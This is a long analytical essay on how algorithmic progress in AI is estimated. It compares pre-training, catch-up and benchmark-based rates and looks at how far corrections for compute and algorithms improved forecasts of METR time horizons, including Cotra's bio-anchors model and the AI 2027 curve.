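Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so those improvements helped about equally at every scale.

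A second change that depended on scale was in how developers divided compute between model size and data. Developers following advice from 2020 made models too large for the amount of data. The "Chinchilla" rule from 2022 is to increase both at the same rate, which saves more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice, though for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

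At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains multiply as follows:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| New balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. The total gain averages 2.1-fold per year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period is only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

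The total is an extrapolation from runs about 100,000 times smaller. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. More careful tuning might also improve the LSTM, since few researchers have studied how to scale it. The experiments are stronger evidence that gains depend on scale than for any particular total.

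### The rate depends on the starting point

If a new method changes how much extra compute improves the score, the simple equation for the score no longer separates gains from better algorithms from gains from more compute. Part of the gain comes from using the new method at a larger scale. Because compute has risen steadily over time, a regression with one term for compute and another for time can attribute that part to time. Readers could then mistake the scaling up of one old method for a series of new ones.

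The measured rate also depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. As the compute of these models grows, their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, a growth rate of zero.

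If compute growth halved on the log scale, the 63% gain would fall to about 28%, because the gain grows only when compute does. A forecaster who assumed the gain was independent of compute would still project 63%. Even so, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) treats the finding as only weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress.

Scale dependence can't explain all the gains in capabilities. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data are the likelier explanation. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run their own experiments on data. They used published comparisons, which they considered too uncertain to include in their total.

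In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025 to compare how much each contributed to progress. The earliest dataset had about 9 billion tokens and contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later ones draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select useful text. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han warn against concluding from this that work on models mattered much less.

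All the estimates of "algorithmic" progress from historical models include gains from better data, because the analyst sees only that a later model needed less compute. This isn't a problem when forecasting how much compute a given capability will need, but it matters if the forecaster wants to know what produced the gains and whether they will continue.

### The dispute over catching up

The highest recent estimates come from measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, the amount by which better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because we would need to know how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than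 anyone gave them.

Scher combined the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, with Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score cut-off, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

| Score cut-off | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute needed |
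|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median is 16-fold. The headline figure of about 60-fold is a weighted geometric mean. Scher chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for cut-offs of 50 and above. The result depends heavily on the cut-off of 45, without which the mean falls from 57-fold to 25-fold. Leaving out the cut-off of 25 as well lowers it to 17-fold.

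The line for the cut-off of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and covers less than seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same cut-off about a week after Grok 3 with far less estimated compute. As Scher points out, nobody invented methods that cut compute tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

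A reader objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the average was still large for what was probably one influential model, and preferred the median.

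Other choices matter more. Scher left out models with the least certain compute estimates, including Grok 4. Adding them raises the median to 70-fold and the rate at a cut-off of 50 from 2-fold to 26,500 trillion-fold. Using only the most certain estimates lowers the median to 13-fold and the rate at a cut-off of 10 from 70-fold to 1.15-fold. When Scher removed one model at a time, the rate at a cut-off of 15 stayed between 8-fold and 13-fold, but at a cut-off of 40 it ranged from 9-fold to almost 17,000-fold.

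Like a record-only series, the method tends to select data points with favourable errors, in this case compute estimates that are too low. If ten models used the same compute and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, the lowest will usually be about three times too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates near 200-fold because a couple of models had mistaken compute figures, which he then corrected.

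Scher defends direct comparison partly because the main estimate from the capability index relies on just 12 Llama models, fewer than his own lines do. The reader replied that the amount of data was a smaller problem than how much the answer changes with choices that shouldn't affect it. The tests with different filters support the reader on the precise rate, but they also support Scher's more modest conclusion that catch-up has been much faster than threefold a year, since most cut-offs give at least tenfold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The two sides' forecasts for the year to September 2026 were close, at 20-fold and about 13-fold.

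Such a rate can leave out costs that developers move from training a model to using it, as happened with two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index's benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the benchmarks cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

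### Which estimates really disagree?

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold (1.8–2.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 6-fold (1–50) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold |
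| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2–50) |

The ranges aren't directly comparable because Gundlach and colleagues' range comes only from changing the exponents by 25%, while Epoch AI's is an 80% interval based on judgement.

Much of the gap between the 2024 estimate and Scher's comes from measuring different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. If pre-training methods improve threefold a year and a one-time tenfold gain occurs within a two-year period, the average improvement over that period is 3 × √10, or about 9.5-fold a year. Averaged over ten years, the same gain would raise the rate only to 3.8-fold a year.

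Distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one, also speeds up catch-up. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so this appears as a roughly 30-fold efficiency gain. But the stronger model must already exist, so distillation doesn't advance the frontier by the same amount. A catch-up rate can therefore greatly overstate how quickly effective compute grows at the frontier, even if it correctly describes how quickly capabilities spread.

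Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, and another is based on the falling price of running models. Developers can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so these two estimates don't confirm each other.

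Most of the disagreement between estimates from the same method is noise. The different rates from the three Llama families and the huge range across Scher's cut-offs come from analyses that each use about two to eight models. Adding more models with known compute would narrow these ranges, especially small and large models trained by the same recipe.

Researchers need experiments that vary compute and methods independently, at scales much closer to the frontier than Gundlach and colleagues could reach, to resolve Whitfill's objection and to learn what happens to scale-dependent gains when compute growth slows. More data of the same sort would not settle either question.

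## When should a forecast correct for algorithmic progress?

Many forecasts don't need an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. A trend in benchmark results already includes the gains from better methods, so a forecaster can extend it directly. A forecaster who starts from training compute has to add those gains, because the compute trend leaves them out.

### Counting the same gains twice

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formula that shows the difference. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C times the gain from better algorithms A. Then, with all growth rates on a log scale,

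growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Their estimate is 0.454, so ten times as much compute with the same methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

METR's trend line measures the left-hand side of this equation, which already contains A. A forecaster who extends the line and then steepens it to allow for better algorithms counts A twice. The table shows how much this double counting changes a forecast that starts from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 3.5-fold a year.

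| Forecast | Horizon growth a year | Doubling time | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain horizon trend | 3.3-fold | 7 months | early 2029 |
| Plain horizon trend plus algorithms | 5.8-fold | 4.7 months | late 2027 |
| Compute alone | 1.9-fold | 13 months | mid-2032 |
| Compute plus algorithms | 3.3-fold | 7 months | early 2029 |

Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend, so double counting would have given the best forecast in the table, but only by luck, because the speed-up had other causes.

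*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as algorithms improve, developers can train equally dangerous models while staying below a regulator's fixed threshold for raw compute. It cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. To keep covering equally capable models after three years, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁴ at the slower rate and to about 5 × 10²⁰ at the faster one.

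### What a plain trend assumes

Extending METR's line past 2028 without a correction assumes that compute and algorithms will together add as much each year as they did before. The usual reason to expect this is that the mix of the two will stay the same, but the total can hold steady even if the mix changes. For example, effective compute grows 14-fold if compute grows fourfold and methods get 3.5 times better, or if compute doubles and methods get seven times better.

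This objection is correct, but the plain trend still requires fewer estimates. It needs only a slope, while splitting it requires a value for ε and a growth rate for each cause, all of them uncertain. If the forecaster doesn't expect the mix to change, the split adds the errors in these estimates without changing the central forecast, as the first and last rows of the table show. The plain trend is therefore the better default until a forecaster has evidence from outside the series that the mix will change.

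There is now evidence for two such changes. Limits on construction and chip supply should slow compute growth from about 2027, and AI assistance may already be speeding up research. The first would lower the forecast and the second would raise it, so a forecaster who allows for only one may do worse than one who ignores both.

A forecaster also has to separate the causes of progress when the question is about one of them. For example, Anthropic's safety threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, which can't be determined from the total pace of progress alone.

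### Cotra's decomposition

Sometimes there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks it can't yet do, he prefers to estimate the resources they require, using the human brain as a guide. He reproduces computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Nobody could have forecast those abilities by extending the measures in the table.

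Ajeya Cotra faced this problem in 2020, when she tried to forecast AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute such a system would take to train with 2020 methods, using several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms

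Each part had its own growth rate and ceiling. For example, spending would level off at around 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and algorithms could improve by only a few more orders of magnitude. A single trend line fitted to effective compute can't represent these separate limits.

However, errors in the parts accumulate. Suppose a forecaster estimates three growth rates from separate sources, each with a standard error of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of 0.15 × √3, or 0.26. After ten years, one standard error is a factor of about 400 in either direction, compared with about 30 for a total measured directly with the same precision as one part. Splitting a measured total is safer because overestimating one part means underestimating another, and the errors cancel as long as the parts' shares of the total stay the same.

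Algorithmic progress was the weakest part of Cotra's forecast, and she wrote that she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed to match the first one halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI.

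Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, and the later figure is 3-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast, a gap that compounds to a factor of more than 50,000 over a decade. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a log scale. She also left out the lengthening of training runs.

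Her downward adjustment explains less than a third of the error in the algorithms term. The published 16-month halving time implies only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, which would also have been much too slow. The larger mistake was to apply a rate from image classification to frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that measured rates differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Even a correction for algorithmic progress that is less than half the right size on a log scale is better than assuming that algorithms never improve. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute, which leaves out algorithmic progress, passes the median of Cotra's anchors, about 10³⁴ FLOP, in August 2046, with an interval from 2039 to 2060. A rough interpolation between the projection's published dates moves this to about 2039 if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year from 2020, and to about 2031 if they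 improve 3-fold a year.

Cotra used single values for quantities she was very unsure of, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Epoch AI built a similar model in 2023 that gave each part a probability distribution. It took its rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision, where the estimate was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. Over ten years, that interval spans gains from 275-fold to 56-million-fold. Epoch AI then multiplied the rate by a factor from a staff poll to allow for the difference between computer vision and transformative AI. The model's median arrival date was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of no arrival before 2084. A range this wide is of little use for planning, but it reflects what the inputs support better than a narrower one would.

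### Tying algorithms to compute

Whitfill and colleagues avoid a separate forecast for algorithms by making algorithmic progress depend on compute. They borrow an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power that laboratories use to test ideas. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

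growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If laboratories divide their computing power between experiments and training in fixed proportions, E and C grow at the same rate. Substituting into the formula for the horizon gives

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where research compute is experimental and training compute together. If its growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. The forecaster doesn't need to know λ or β, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already contains them.

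The model predicts that, with methods held fixed, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after they adjusted for differences in the balance between model size and training data.

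The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires 14-fold annual growth in effective compute if ε is 0.454. Training compute grows fourfold a year, leaving about 3.5-fold for algorithms. A more careful calculation by Whitfill and colleagues gives the same figure, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Their estimate covers both pre-training and post-training, but its value for ε is based on only two model families.

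The projection of future compute combines OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in the press, with the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Compared with the plain trend, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth falls after the slowdown.

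The data points level off slightly for the largest models, so Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve that lets ε fall as compute rises. Adding this one term to a fit on 30 points from two model families raised the share of variation explained from 95% to 97%, but it lengthened the forecast delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

### Do algorithms slow when compute slows?

The comparison of Llama and Qwen models holds methods fixed, so it can't test the assumption that researchers would find fewer improvements with less compute.

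The best support comes from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some algorithmic gains depend on scale, so they shrink when compute grows more slowly. Slower growth could also cause developers to miss new gains of this kind, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unpromising in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as developers have the training compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until developers had enough compute to use it.

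Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found contrary evidence. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some advances would continue even if the world's supply of compute froze, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

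Barnett's result is weaker if a few innovations produce most of the gain, because half of the innovations could then account for much less than half of the progress. But he also found that the compute required by the more compute-intensive innovations doubled each year. Research compute has grown faster than that, so its growth could slow considerably and still keep up with those requirements.

Economic data don't settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace research compute with researchers. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but hardly substitutes in a second model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, so extra researchers achieve little there without extra compute.

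Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if progress also depends on human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could grow much faster than OpenAI's staff. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how efficiently AI systems use experimental compute when they do research, and found that Claude Opus 5.0 used it more efficiently when it spent more tokens on thinking. The most expensive set-up was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model at its maximum reasoning setting, and cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra spending may have gained nothing, but the overall finding suggests that laboratories might make up for scarce experimental compute by spending more tokens on thinking.

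Recent progress also fits the model badly. In the OpenAI data, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold a year, so under this model research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year too. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and METR found that compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Algorithmic progress can evidently speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, though it might still slow down if compute became scarce.

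The table shows the range of possible effects if compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a log scale. Each row starts from the seven-month trend.

| Assumption about algorithms | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time | Doublings in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They speed up enough to offset the loss | none | 7 months | 5.1 |
| They keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 26% | 9.5 months | 3.8 |
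| They depend on compute and human staff | 45% | 12.7 months | 2.8 |
| They depend on compute alone | 50% | 14 months | 2.6 |

If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, the plain trend is 1.3 doublings too high after three years. A forecaster who expects compute to slow, and doesn't expect algorithmic progress to speed up, should therefore lower the forecast. The evidence doesn't show whether to lower it by one doubling or by two and a half.

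### Conditions for a justified correction

A correction removes a bias and adds an estimation error. Let δ be the true effect of the neglected cause on the forecast, and τ the standard error of the forecaster's estimate of it. Ignoring the cause adds δ² to the expected squared error, and correcting in full adds τ². A forecaster who applies only a fraction w of the correction adds

(1 − w)²δ² + w²τ²

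which is smallest when w = δ²/(δ² + τ²). Suppose a compute slowdown should lower the three-year forecast by about two doublings, give or take one. The best fraction is then 4/5, or 1.6 doublings. If the effect were half a doubling with the same uncertainty, the best fraction would be only 1/5.

This calculation works only if τ is accurate, so the size of the correction should be estimated from data other than the series being forecast. A short series can't provide reliable estimates of both the trend and the correction, because the same noise would affect both. The forecaster should also name the cause before fitting, because almost any bend in a chart will be near some event that could plausibly explain it. The final interval should include the uncertainty in the correction, which Cotra's single values left out.

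Forecasters also need to be equally willing to correct upwards and downwards. If five possible corrections all have a true effect of zero, and each is estimated with a standard error of half a doubling, someone who applies only those that lower the forecast will lower it by one doubling on average. Cotra adjusted her published rate in one direction, though she said others might reasonably adjust it in the other. Whitfill and colleagues' model can represent a compute slowdown, but they acknowledge that they assume there will be no surge driven by AI researchers.

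The last condition is that the corrected forecast predicts new data better than the uncorrected one. Nobody can test a correction for a compute slowdown this way until compute growth slows. In the meantime, researchers could check whether developers whose compute grew faster also improved their models faster.

Adding algorithmic progress to a forecast from raw compute meets most of these conditions. Forecasters know the cause in advance, and researchers have measured its size on many models, though their estimates vary enough to account for most of the width of the final interval. A benchmark trend already includes algorithmic progress, so adding it would count it twice, whether or not the correction meets the conditions. Correcting a benchmark trend for slower compute growth is justified from about 2027, provided the forecaster also allows for faster research.

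### Inference compute

Benchmark scores have risen partly because developers now use much more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, during tests. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best model of the day on three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

They measured how much this contributed by fitting scores against release date, with and without a term for the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, they used 53 models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Scores rose by 1.30 a year on a log-odds scale without the cost term and by 0.68 with it. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. On a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark, holding cost fixed reduced the trend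 by about a fifth or less.

The correction breaks down on record-setting models alone:

| Benchmark | Record-setting models | Yearly gain, cost ignored | Yearly gain, cost held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

For AIME, the fit to the five record-setting models implies that spending more makes a model worse at mathematics. Fitting 42 models gives a cost effect of the same size but the opposite sign. Cost and release date rise together among the record-setters, and five points are too few to separate their effects. A forecaster therefore needs the larger sample to estimate the correction and should then apply it to the frontier trend.

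Many evaluations use fixed test budgets, which call for a correction in the other direction. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On several benchmarks, including very hard mathematics and cybersecurity, scores kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A trend measured at one small budget can therefore understate progress, and the error may grow with each generation of models.

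Which correction to make depends on what is being forecast. To forecast the best result that anyone can buy, a forecaster should extend a trend measured at generous budgets without correcting for growth in spending, as long as spending can keep growing. To forecast what a user will get for a fixed sum, the forecaster should hold cost fixed. This differs from holding compute fixed, because a dollar buys more computing each year. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Forecasters could then fit a separate plain trend at each level of spending, without estimating a correction.

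## Have plain or corrected forecasts predicted better?

Since March 2025, several forecasters have published dated predictions of METR's time horizons. Comparing them with later measurements tests both the plain trend and the corrections to it on data the forecasters hadn't seen.

### METR's two trends of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or perhaps every four months since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster rate was based on only six models. Correcting the trend to that rate was risky because it relied on the last few points of a short series.

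The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.2 hours | 8.6 hours | 17.4 hours |
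| GPT-6 Astra, by November 2026 | 6.6 hours | 31 hours | about 40 hours |

The last measurement, reported by Faisal, is a horizon of one working week. By then the seven-month trend's forecast was 2.6 doublings too low and the four-month trend's was about a third of a doubling too low. METR's change of tasks explains little of the difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the revised tasks is about an hour, and starting the forecasts from there raises each of them by only a fifth.

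METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implied 2.6 to 3.8 doublings over this period, but the record doubled about 5.6 times. The interval covered uncertainty about the size of a constant growth rate, but not the possibility that the rate would change.

The faster trend looked less convincing partway through 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that developers would scale up reinforcement learning enough to reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that, and no measured model passed eight hours until February 2026.

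Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time predicted later results well. Extended from GPT-5's time horizon on the revised tasks, it gives a horizon of 40 hours by late November 2026, while the 210-day doubling time gives 17 hours.

*METR Time Horizons* made the opposite correction in early 2026, predicting that growth would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used too much of developers' compute to keep expanding so fast. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the slowdown hasn't begun, though the forecast still has a year to run.

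### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest measured horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. She raised that to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. Her median implies a doubling every 5.7 months, so she corrected only partway towards the faster trend of doubling every four months.

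Cotra soon judged this far too low. METR had estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one working week is close to the 80th percentile of her original forecast. It is 0.7 doublings above that forecast's median and 1.3 doublings below her revised guess, so with a month left, the original forecast looks better.

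The second forecast implied a reasonable pace. Going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires one doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's latest estimate. The error probably came from the starting point, because Opus 4.6's 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, the same pace gives about 48 hours in November. Any chance error in the latest record affects every forecast that starts from it, whereas a line fitted to all the models depends less on any single measurement.

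### The theory behind the AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman within a few years. One appendix is a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The model gave roughly 40% weight to an exponential horizon curve and about the same to a faster-than-exponential one.

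The theoretical argument for the faster curve is that a system able to do any task can do tasks of any length, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. Thomas Kwa calls this a good argument in his note for METR.

There are also reasons to expect the change at finite task lengths. The model's creators thought that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Cotra observes that longer projects divide more easily into parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might manage much larger projects by dividing up the work, and the horizon would jump with little gain in underlying ability.

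An important objection is that METR counts absolute success. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a system as good as the best humans could still have a finite horizon, as the *AI 2027* appendix acknowledged. Even if growth must eventually become faster than exponential, the argument doesn't establish when or by how much.

### How the curve worked

The curve started in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take

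4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity 45 months after it starts. Solving for the horizon t months after the start gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

This is a hyperbola with q equal to 6.6, from the same family as the curve an analyst fitted after GPT-5's release. The model then accelerated both curves further to allow for AI speeding up research, so even its "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially.

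In June 2025, a computational physicist who had checked the model's code published a long critique. The model makes each doubling of AI's time horizon take 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on how capable AI is at the start. When another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The model treated the 10% as certain, although it affected the forecast more than almost any other number.

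The research speed-up had a similar problem. Applied to past years, its equation implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's own creators estimated that AI tools had sped progress up by 3% to 30%. The full model had at least nine parameters. The critic also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

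Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. His May 2025 revision had already treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030 under his preferred method. But he still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He defended complexity by arguing that a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters, and he asked what better model people should use.

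The critic declined to offer an alternative forecast and instead recommended plans that work under many different futures. That may be good advice, but it doesn't remove the need for a forecast. A plain trend was one alternative, but by November 2026 METR's seven-month doubling trend had predicted less accurately than the curve the critic attacked.

### How the curve compares with later measurements

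The next table applies the 10% rule from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release onward, without the extra research speed-up. It starts at 15 minutes for 80% success, as the model did, and at 50 minutes for 50% success. For comparison, it also includes an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling time.

| Model | Success rate | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
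| GPT-5 | 50% | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 34 minutes | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mythos Preview | 50% | 6.6 hours | 8.6 hours | 17.4 hours |
| Mythos Preview | 80% | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours | about 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 21 hours | 51 hours | about 40 hours |

The two curves barely differ for the first year. By November 2026, the shrinking doubling time gives a forecast a third of a doubling too high, and the constant one gives a forecast almost a full doubling too low. A constant four-month trend was just as close as the shrinking doubling time, so the measurements so far fit both faster-than-exponential growth and exponential growth with a shorter doubling time from the beginning. By November 2027 their forecasts will be far apart, at about 4,700 hours for the shrinking doubling time and about 250 for the four-month trend.

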